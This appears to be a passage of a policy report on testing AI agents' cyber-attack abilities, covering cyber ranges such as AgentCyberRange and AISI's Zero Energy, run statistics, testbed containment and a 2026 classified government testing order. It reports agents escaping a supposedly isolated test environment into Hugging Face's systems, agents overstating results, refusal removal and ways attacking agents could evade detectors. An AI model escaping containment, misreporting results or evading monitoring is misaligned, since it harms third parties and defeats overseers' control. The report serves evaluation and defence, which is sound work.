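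Repeated attempts matter as much as skill. An agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, and a 95% chance in 60. This suits an attacker who is searching code on his own computer. On a monitored network, a failed attempt may give him away. If each failure has a 20% chance of ending the attack, his chance of ever succeeding is:

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21%

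If detection improves to 50%, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 10%. A test with unlimited attempts and no defender won't show this effect, so researchers should record the success rate for a single attempt and what a real monitoring team would have noticed.

**Which steps of an attack resist automation?** Dotterrer and colleagues judge that agents often stop after reaching one objective, choose targets badly and perform inconsistently. They also cite agents that succeeded on artificial networks but found nothing on live company ones. These judgements come from four military researchers who met weekly for three months, and are supported by other people's experiments. Models have improved since.

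Existing tests also omit steps such as chaining several exploits together and controlling infected machines remotely, as Zhuo and colleagues point out. A step can look difficult because agents fail at it or because nobody has tested it. Dividing a hospital's network into sections gains time if agents struggle to move between machines, but if nobody has tested this, the hospital may be relying on a weakness the agents do not have.

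Guo and colleagues suggest that defenders and attackers may not find the same flaws, because AI models search partly at random. A defender could then spend more than the attacker and still miss the flaw that the attacker finds. Withers adds that how much these flaws overlap affects how widely the United States should share its tools. If a stronger model finds every flaw that a weaker one does, foreign users of weaker models pose less danger.

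Researchers could test this cheaply by running several models many times over the same code and measuring how quickly they stop finding new flaws. Suppose a defender's model finds 60 flaws in a program and an attacker's finds 40, with 30 in common. The attacker then has 10 that the defender missed. If the searches are independent, the program contains about 80 flaws (60 × 40 ÷ 30), of which the two models together found 70. Models trained on similar data probably find the same easy flaws, so the true total would be higher.

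**What traces do attacking agents leave?** Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to vary their methods and to work through a system's normal functions, which would defeat detectors that look for known patterns. But agents may still leave recognisable traces, such as issuing commands faster than a person, repeating a failed step with small changes, or investigating every trivial error. These are guesses, and an attacker could hide some of these traces by slowing the agent down. A research team could let human testers and agents attack the same network, then check whether a detector trained on one model's attacks recognises another's. The logs of such experiments may be more useful to defenders than the agents' scores.

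**Which defences raise the attacker's costs most?** The best models need a lot of computing power, which Withers thinks may favour attackers. Suppose a thorough search of one program costs $2,000. A company that uses 3,000 programs would pay $6 million to search them all, while an attacker can search just ten for $20,000. But if a thousand companies use the same 3,000 programs, they could share one search for $6,000 each. This is a good argument for publicly funded searches of widely used open-source software. Sharing doesn't help with software written specially for one water utility.

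Other defences remove whole classes of flaw. Mathematical proof, for example, can show that a program never writes outside its own memory, but it has been very expensive. Guo and colleagues note that specialists took tens of person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system core. If AI cut that to a few months, attackers would waste their time searching for memory errors in programs verified this way.

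Deception might be cheaper still. An agent that chases minor errors could waste time on a decoy server, and defenders could plant text that misleads it. Dotterrer and colleagues describe planted instructions as the main unsolved security problem of language models, and an attacker's model has the same weakness. Researchers should compare all these measures on one scale, such as how much each dollar the defender spends raises the attacker's cost per successful break-in.

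### What universities can and cannot do

AI companies have the models, the computing power and many of the best engineers, but they also have products to sell. Withers found that, under competitive pressure, several had shortened their safety tests or published the results weeks or months after release. Government agencies know more about foreign attackers, but they classify much of what they know. University researchers can publish unwelcome results about both the companies and the agencies.

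Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used public records of disclosed flaws to study a company's access programme without relying on the company's own account of its success. Universities also train future agency and company staff, who learn more from building an attacking agent and defending against it than from reading a confidential report about one.

Researchers' most obvious shortage is computing power. A careful study might use 50 tasks, four harnesses, five computing budgets and ten repetitions, or 10,000 runs per model. At $30 a run, testing one model would cost $300,000 and testing five would cost $1.5 million, which is 70% of the University of Virginia's entire subcontract under DARPA's CASTLE programme. The results would also start to become outdated when the next models appeared.

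Funding alone will not get researchers a model that complies, because commercial models refuse many requests to attack systems, even in legitimate tests. Guo and colleagues describe a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most requests to generate attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-4o complied but rarely succeeded. A low score may therefore reflect either refusals or a lack of ability, and if attackers can remove the refusals, only a lack of ability is reassuring.

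Researchers can remove refusals from downloadable models, but these models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones. Dotterrer and colleagues recommend special access for trusted users, mainly military and professional testers. Universities need a similar arrangement that lets them publish their findings without the developer's approval.

Universities also lack data from working networks, which an agency could supply through a shared testbed.

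Legal protection for researchers is incomplete too. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, or an AI company from closing the account of a researcher whose prompts look like an attack. A grant agreement could require the model's supplier to agree not to sue or close accounts over approved experiments, and the grant could pay for legal advice.

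### The money available

In 2023, the National Science Foundation awarded about $20 million over five years to the ACTION institute, led by the University of California, Santa Barbara, which develops AI agents that work with human defenders. The same year, it awarded $18 million to the University of Southern California and Northeastern University for SPHERE, a shared testbed for security and privacy experiments. Both awards came before the models that now cause most concern. SPHERE could host some of the research described here if its operators added suitable networks and strict isolation for attacking agents.

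The foundation also leads the National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers computing time, data and access to models, many of them donated by companies. Its value for studying attacking agents depends on whether the donated models refuse to carry out attacks.

DARPA's support is more closely tied to particular projects, such as the CASTLE grants and the $29.5 million in prizes for the AI Cyber Challenge. The Energy Department works mainly through its national laboratories, such as Oak Ridge. The federal roadmap for 2025 does not give the department's spending.

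University researchers also have to plan around unstable budgets. For fiscal year 2026 the administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress rejected most of the cut, but universities will hesitate to hire engineers for five-year positions after such a proposal. A project on the traces left by attacking agents would fit neither the White House's research priorities for fiscal year 2028 nor the search for spare grant money under the June 2026 order.

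Ten university teams at $2 million a year each would cost $100 million over five years, which is five times the ACTION award but modest by federal standards. That would pay for repeated tests of new models and permanent technical staff, but not for training a frontier model, which universities should not attempt with this money.

### Publishing results that attackers could use

The basic federal rule, National Security Decision Directive 189 of 1985, is that the results of unclassified fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification where national security requires control. The federal policies on "dual-use research of concern", which require extra review of some experiments, were written for biology. No equivalent policy covers a university that trains an attacking agent. In practice, researchers rely on coordinated vulnerability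 disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately and wait for a repair before publishing it.

That custom works for a single flaw, because a repair eventually makes it safer to discuss. It does not work for a general method of finding flaws, which no vendor can patch. Withers suggests releasing powerful tools in phases, so that the maintainers of critical software can use them first. Together with the release tiers that Zhuo and colleagues propose, this suggests different rules for different products of the research:

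| Product | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Test methods, costs and success rates | Publish at once, but keep some tasks secret so that developers cannot train on them |
| A flaw and a working exploit | Publish after the repair is available and users have had time to install it |
| A new harness | First check how much it adds to free tools; give it to defenders early if it adds a lot |
| Logs of attacks | Share full logs with vetted defenders; publish a version without the exploits |
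| A trained attacking agent | Keep it in the range and let other teams test it there |

The last rule prevents other researchers from examining the agent, so they cannot fully check the results. Letting them bring their own test networks to the range would solve part of the problem. The funding agency and the university should agree on all these rules before the work begins. Doctoral students need to publish to graduate, and a restriction imposed in the fourth year of a project could keep them from finishing their degrees.

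## Open evaluations: published cyber ranges and what they can measure

In an open evaluation, the testers publish their tasks, methods and results so that others can repeat the work. The public tests of 2026 leave little doubt that AI agents can break into small practice networks without help. They provide weaker evidence about which of two models is better, or how agents would perform on monitored networks. Each test also becomes too easy for the best models within months, so a government that wants to keep measuring them has to fund new ranges regularly.

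### From exam questions to simulated companies

The easiest test to run is a set of questions with known answers, such as which of four settings would stop a given attack. A computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes. But a model can pass by remembering a textbook, and a high score does not show that it can use what it knows.

In capture-the-flag puzzles, which come from hacking competitions, an agent must exploit a deliberate weakness to reach a hidden string of text, the flag, and report it as proof that it got in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a suite of these puzzles. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts 70 of them into four levels, from 18 that suit a data analyst with little security knowledge to 8 that usually take ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert-level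 task before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on such tasks 73% of the time. But each puzzle tests only one skill, and the agent knows that there is a weakness to find.

Other tests use known flaws in real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The agent has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns more credit the further it gets. In July 2026 the leading American models averaged 76.2%, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 100%, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In these tests the agent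 doesn't have to find the flaw, choose a target or move to a second machine.

A multi-step attack on a cyber range includes those decisions. The four kinds of test compare as follows:

| Test | What success shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model knows the facts | Whether it can act on them |
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | It has one skill | Whether it can find targets and combine skills |
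| Reproduction of a known flaw | It can attack real software | Whether it could find the flaw, or use the access afterwards |
| Multi-step range | It can plan and combine steps across machines | Whether it would succeed on other networks, or against defenders |

Tasks that are harder for people are not always harder for a model. Irregular, a private company that tests models for developers, has a set of tasks on real software and hardware. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's July 2026 model, solved 14% of the tasks labelled easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. An agency that waited for models to master the easy tasks before worrying about the hard ones would have missed that this model could already solve some of them.

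### AgentCyberRange

In June 2026, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published the most complete open range. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in two parts, one on websites and one on company networks. The researchers also released the tasks and the software that runs and scores them.

The first part has 15 real web applications with 110 flaws. One is GeoServer, the mapping program through which intruders entered a federal agency in 2024. Of the flaws, 56 were already public and 18 were not. The researchers added the other 36, for example by removing a check on which files a user may open, and placed them where an agent has to explore the site to find them.

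The second part has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. Only 43 lie on an intended attack route, and the rest are decoys or ordinary services. The agent starts outside with the address of an entry point and must work inward. Some machines restart periodically, so the agent loses access unless it has arranged a way back in. Some run antivirus software, and on a few networks another AI agent acts as a defender and reacts to suspicious behaviour such as repeated failed logins.

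Software checks each claimed success. To get credit for a database flaw, an agent must retrieve a random string the testers placed in the database, and the software then checks that the agent attacked the web page listed in the answer key. On the networks, the agent must leave a marker file on each machine it captures. These checks are necessary because agents overstate their results. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that attackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025 had to verify its findings by hand because it sometimes invented results.

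Liu and colleagues tested six models. Four ran in harnesses supplied by their makers, and the other two, which had none, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model had three attempts at each task, with a limit of two hours and 150 steps on a website or 500 on a network.

| Model and harness | Web flaws, average attempt | Web flaws, any of three attempts | Network targets, average attempt | Network targets, any of three attempts |
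|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max, Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6, Kimi Code | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The most useful results come from repeating the test with hints. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the addresses of the vulnerable web pages, its average score doubled to 32.1%. Adding the type of each flaw raised it only to 33.0%, so its main difficulty was finding the right page. Without hints, it found 35% of the flaws two actions, such as clicks, from the starting page, but 11% of those six actions away. On the company networks, a map barely helped, while a list of specific weaknesses raised the score from 31.7% to 46.3%.

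On the networks, agents wasted many steps on machines with no weakness. In one case they broke into an internal wiki but did not search it properly for the passwords that led to the next machine. None of the six models got past that point, and neither did an agent designed for penetration testing. Agents also repeatedly set off decoys and left warnings in the logs. These results agree with Dotterrer and colleagues' judgement that agents choose targets badly, and extend it to models from the spring of 2026. On the websites, agents sometimes found real flaws that were missing from the answer key. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program.

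Liu and colleagues list several limits. The ranges leave out phishing, cloud accounts, attacks through software suppliers, and the Windows domains many companies use to manage staff accounts. Giving the models more steps or better tools might raise their scores. The researchers excluded 12 network attempts in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue, so its score covers only the attempts it did not refuse. The time limit may also have affected the ranking, since GLM-5.1 used an average of 111 of its 120 minutes on the networks and might have scored higher if the connection to it had been faster.

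### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

AISI publishes results from its own range, The Last Ones, but not the tasks. The range simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The builders planted the weaknesses, nobody defends the network, and the agent starts with access to it. AISI usually gives each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

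In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos had finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 3 of 10. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before.

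In July, CAISI, the testing centre at the US agency NIST, also published results from The Last Ones in a joint report with UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 finished 1 run in 10 and reached step 17 on average. The leading American models reached step 28.5, and the strongest finished 6 or 7 runs in 10. The United States can therefore take part in this kind of half-open testing without building everything itself, and separately from the classified test that the White House ordered in June.

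AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. The security company SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range has stronger protections than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route to the goal. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

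On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two models had solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with a twelfth cut short by a computer fault, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure reported in headlines. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

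The two models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, and AISI had not seen this behaviour on earlier ranges. Six months before, the agents in AgentCyberRange had mostly failed at long chains of steps. The two ranges are too different for a direct comparison, but a hospital should no longer count on an agent failing to complete an attack once it is inside the network.

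AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better harness or a larger budget could only help the models, but the results may overstate how well they would do on the network AISI intended. A badly configured router let the models reach internal services from the start, although AISI had meant them to break in from outside. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they did not work well with the simulation. The models might have solved the intended range too, but nobody has tested that. AISI plans to correct the router and test starting positions outside and inside the network.

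### How many runs are enough

An agent's path through a network depends partly on chance, so ten runs give only a rough estimate of its success rate. If an agent succeeds in three of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. An agent with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in only about one in 40 series of ten runs, and an agent with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. For six successes in ten, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

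These two uncertainty ranges overlap too much to distinguish a model that scored three from one that scored six. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in 20 runs, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six and three about 37% of the time. The newer Mythos may well have been better than the older one or GPT-5.5, but the number of completed attacks does not establish this. There is better evidence that Kimi K3 was weaker, since chance would produce a split as uneven as one and seven only about 2% of the time.

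A perfect score also leaves some doubt. Twelve successes in 12 runs fit any true rate above about 74%, so GPT-6.2 Astra might still fail one run in four. The number of runs needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin m is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

Estimating a rate near 50% with a margin of error of 10 percentage points takes about 96 runs. Detecting a large difference between models takes fewer. With about 40 runs of each model, testers would have roughly an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 60%.

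Time limits repeated runs more than money does. AISI put the cost of a full run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so 96 runs would cost about $8,200. On Zero Energy, 96 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would cost about $16,100, but at 15.4 hours each, they would occupy a single copy of the range for two months. Six copies could finish the runs in about ten days, so a testbed meant to produce reliable results needs enough computers to run several copies at once.

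Testers can also learn more from each run by recording how far the agent got. An agent that stops at step 30 and one that stops at step 3 both count as failures, but they pose different risks. AISI cautions that the step count does not show why an agent stopped. The agent may have lacked the skill for one step or lost track of a long plan.

Repeated attempts also help less when they keep finding the same flaws. In three attempts on AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 found 31 web flaws, or 28% of the total, and it found 14 of those in only one attempt. The usual formula for repeated attempts, which assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, would predict about 41% at the same average rate. It therefore exaggerates what an attacker gains by trying again when some flaws are harder to find than others.

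Repeated runs on one network also cannot make it representative of others. The best agents captured nearly everything on some AgentCyberRange networks and barely got past the entry point on others. AISI treats comparisons from its ranges as weaker evidence than those from its narrow tasks because it has so few ranges. With a budget for 96 runs, an agency would usually learn more from 12 runs on each of eight networks than from 96 on one.

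### Weaknesses of published tests

Anyone can download all of AgentCyberRange, so later models may have been trained on its tasks. When the best score on ExploitBench rises from 76% to 100% in a few months, outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise comes from memorization rather than skill. Testers can check for memorization by keeping a matching set of tasks private. If a model scores 60% on the public networks and 35% on equally difficult private ones, memorization probably accounts for much of the gap. Private tasks can leak too, because testing a commercial model usually means sending every task to its developer's computers. Testers therefore need the developer's written promise not to keep records of the tasks or train on them.

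Tests can also become too easy even if their solutions never leak. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its narrow tasks because, without the limit, they succeed too often for it to measure any difference. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first Astra model tested on it succeeded. A five-year grant for one range would mostly pay for an obsolete test, so the grant should cover a new range every few months.

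The Last Ones has no defenders, and Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines but no staff to respond. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, given how those companies manage their security. Both statements can be true because many organisations have no such team.

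AISI said in May that it would add active defences to its tests. An easy first step would be to give the logs of finished runs to a professional monitoring team and ask when it would have intervened. This would not show how the attacking agent would have reacted to being caught. Testing that requires live opponents in the range. Defending agents that other researchers train in simulators could fill this role, which would let one experiment test both attack and defence.

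A simulated company is also simpler than a real one. Zero Energy had no cloud accounts, real users or forgotten old systems. To test models in more realistic conditions, AISI had frontier models search a staging copy of its own research platform for configuration errors, and its staff fixed several real problems as a result. Hospitals and utilities could offer similar copies of their systems to a shared testbed, and they would benefit regardless of how the models scored.

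Each score in AgentCyberRange measures a model and a harness together. A better harness might have moved Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of GPT-5.5, so the ranking is weak evidence about the models alone. Testers could publish two scores for each model, one with a simple harness that stays the same from year to year and one with the best harness they can build. Scores with the simple harness would show the trend, and scores with the best harness would come closer to what a determined attacker could do.

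A published range can help attackers. Liu and colleagues reported the unpublished flaws to the software's developers before including them, and in some cases waited until they were fixed. A publicly funded range should always wait. Automatic scoring creates a subtler risk, because a network that resets itself and marks each success is also a good place to train an attacking agent by trial and error. Human hackers have had free practice networks for years, but those were not built to run thousands of attempts unattended.

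Delayed release would reduce this risk. Testers could publish results immediately and release each range once a harder one has replaced it. By then the best models would gain little from practising on it, although weaker models that anyone can download might still improve. AISI's current practice of publishing results and withholding tasks is safer, but outsiders have to trust its account of the test. For example, the public learned about the faulty router only because AISI chose to disclose it.

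Readers can find problems in AgentCyberRange on their own. For example, its network scores correspond to 41 targets, but its description of the ranges lists 43 machines on the attack routes. The difference is small and may have a simple explanation, which anyone with the files can look for. A national programme could publish most of its ranges after a delay and keep a few private as a check.

### When agents leave the test

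In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment the company believed was isolated. They reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Meta made a similar announcement in August, and Anthropic's agents submitted visa applications to the State Department during testing.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to the many news reports that described OpenAI's models as having gone rogue, because this description shifts responsibility away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment. The models were looking for a way through a computer system, as instructed, and nobody had reliably enforced a boundary. The criticism is fair, and it is also practical, because any university or company can improve its containment without waiting for better-behaved models. But the models got out partly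 by finding a flaw that nobody knew about, so anyone running a testbed with a strong attacking agent has to assume that some of its barriers have such flaws.

In a statement on the incidents, the NCSC called for real-time oversight and clear plans for responding to the unexpected, and warned that detecting a problem afterwards would not be enough. This leads to five requirements for a testbed.

**Verified isolation.** OpenAI believed its environment was isolated, and AISI's own review missed the fault in its router. Before each series of tests, someone who did not build the range should try to reach the outside world from the agent's starting machine. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. The instructions in AgentCyberRange tell agents that the network is up and that they can install more tools, so anyone who reuses it for stronger models should keep copies of the tools inside the range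 instead. A commercial model still needs a connection to its developer's computers, but that connection should carry only the model's text, through a relay the agent cannot alter.

A university might use a federal agency's grant to test a company's model on a cloud provider's machines. If an agent escapes, each of the four organisations could assume that another is dealing with it. The grant should name one person who can halt the test without asking the others, and one organisation that is responsible for any damage.

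**Live monitoring.** The median run lasts 15.4 hours, so the testbed needs staff on duty at all hours. Ten days of testing on six copies of Zero Energy would take about 30 eight-hour shifts. If each shift costs $600, monitoring would cost $18,000, slightly more than the model fees. A research team that budgets only for computing would have to run its agents without monitoring.

A range should have a stop procedure. Software should cut the range's connections as soon as an agent contacts any address outside it, because a person might take several minutes to notice. Staff then have to stop every copy of the agent, cancel any passwords or access keys it has obtained, and preserve the machines as evidence. They should rehearse this before the first test, including the case where the agent has already reached someone else's computer.

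The owner of a breached system may not notice for weeks, as in the GeoServer case. A testbed whose agent has entered someone else's system has a complete record of what the agent did, so it can tell the owner which machines to check and what to look for. It should send this notice within a day, before it finishes its own investigation, and copy CISA in case the agent reached other systems. Researchers may hesitate for fear of a lawsuit or losing their funding, so the funding agency should state beforehand that it will penalise a late report more heavily than an honest accident.

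## Closed evaluations: the classified tests ordered in June 2026

Only a small group of officials can check the tests that President Trump ordered in June 2026 to decide which AI models count as covered frontier models, whereas anyone can check the results of AgentCyberRange. The government has good reasons to hide many of the tasks, but much weaker reasons for also withholding the scheme's rules.

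### What section 3 of the order requires

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to create the tests and a way for companies to take part. The three agencies had to consult several other offices, including NIST.

Under section 3(a), the agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model is covered. The NSA's director makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and defence department officials. The list does not include the Commerce Department, even though it runs CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models.

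The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA's director sets the threshold, decides which models cross it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes both, and objects that one official would set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how close its model came to the threshold.

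Section 3(b) describes a voluntary process in which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and use. The two can also choose together which "trusted partners" get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the government may see a model well before the public does. If a company planned to give its partners a model on 1 March 2027 and everyone else on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January. Thirty days is still a tight schedule for testing, because testers with a single copy of a range like Zero Energy could fit in only about 46 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed.

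Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Congress could still require one by law.

Critics doubt that the scheme is as voluntary as it looks. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objected that a developer who declines to take part can still have its model labelled as covered. The order's text does allow this, since the NSA could test a released model as an ordinary customer and then declare it covered. However, the order attaches no penalty to the label.

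Companies are more likely to feel pressure from elsewhere. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). A judge has temporarily blocked parts of that action, but a developer that sells to the government may still not feel free to refuse the NSA.

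### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. Observers had expected to see the details because the order classifies the testing process but not the framework. The official said the White House does not have to share a document with everyone just because it is unclassified.

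The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people briefed on that meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that it covers closed frontier models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials also asked for models as close as possible to their public form. That makes the results more relevant to what people will use, but leaves the developer less time to fix problems.

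Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September adds that attendees could not scan or photograph the final text, so companies are partly working from memory. One person familiar with the process described the definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean".

The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The NSA can still test these models without anyone's permission after their release, including Chinese ones like Kimi K3. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so testing American open-weight models before release would be especially useful.

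It is hard to tell who has joined because neither the administration nor the companies have to disclose who takes part or what the reviews find, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". He also stressed the importance of working with "safety institutes" in the United States and Britain, so the review may have gone through CAISI's older arrangements. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted access to all the models, but he did not name any participating company.

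On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accept that the government may need to withhold some parts. But they argue that sharing the rules only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needs to see the rules before it legislates. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a more practical worry that companies that were not briefed may not opt in. This is the most serious objection for the administration, because few companies will volunteer for a review whose terms they have not read.

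### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI began arranging tests with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give it early access to their models, and Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated their terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

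Developers often supply model versions with reduced safeguards, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, so refusals should not distort the results. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce. The government therefore already had voluntary access and a way to combine civilian and intelligence expertise. The order added a formal threshold and gave the decision to the NSA, but it does not mention CAISI's agreements or explain how they fit with the new framework.

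Spy agencies and the Commerce Department had disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported on White House moves to rein in CAISI. In a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Republican senator Ted Budd responded to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish as much as possible.

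CAISI published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's AISI in July, so any ban either had exceptions or took full effect later. By November it had stopped publishing research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said its staff now also report informally to a White House office.

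CAISI still helps write guidance. On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for organisations whose agents exceed their instructions during training or testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Among other things, the agencies recommend using independent auditors and telling the public about incidents as early as feasible, both of which would also benefit the government's own classified tests.

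### Reasons to keep a test secret

Secret tasks can leak when testers run a model on its developer's computers. If the government keeps the model in its own secure environment, as the framework reportedly provides, the tasks don't have to reach the developer. This would protect the tasks better than a developer's promise not to train on them.

The NSA can also use material that no university has. Its tests could copy parts of a military network, imitate methods that foreign intelligence services have used, or include unpublished software flaws. They could therefore be more realistic than tests on a simulated company built for research.

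Detailed results can also help attackers. If testers reported that a particular model usually gets past a monitoring product common in hospitals, criminals would know which model to use and whom to attack. That is a good reason to withhold the details. It is a weak reason to withhold every score, though, because AISI already publishes overall results for the strongest models, and criminals can compare models by trying them.

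### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes testers' mistakes harder to find. The public learned about the badly configured router in Zero Energy only because AISI disclosed it, and a similar fault could remain in a classified range for years. Luck can also affect the outcome. If the threshold were five successes in ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 40% would reach it about 37% of the time, and its developer would have no way to check the runs and object.

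Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* contrasts this with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies combine published criteria with records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review. The comparison is fair for the criteria but works less well for the test tasks, because an AI model, unlike a drug, can be trained on published tasks to pass the test.

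Public incident reports would give outsiders another way to check a secret test. If they learned that a model had broken into a company after officials judged it harmless, they would know the test had missed something. But the framework contains no process for reporting incidents publicly, according to Axios. The president's new task force is considering mandatory reports from developers, according to MeriTalk. The government would learn more from these, but outsiders would learn little unless officials published at least a summary.

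Classified tests also shut out most university researchers, who lack security clearances and so cannot suggest, for example, a harness that would make the model stronger. The government could hire some of them as cleared consultants, but they could not publish what they found.

The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, because it conducts offensive operations. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, it has been experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see whether the model can find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency that wants models for its own operations has a reason to set the threshold low, because participating developers would then offer it more models early.

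The order calls for rules on how the government may use a model during the 30 days, but these are part of the unpublished framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the NSA may use a developer's unreleased model against a foreign network. Publishing that rule would reveal nothing about the tests.

### When a test uncovers a new flaw

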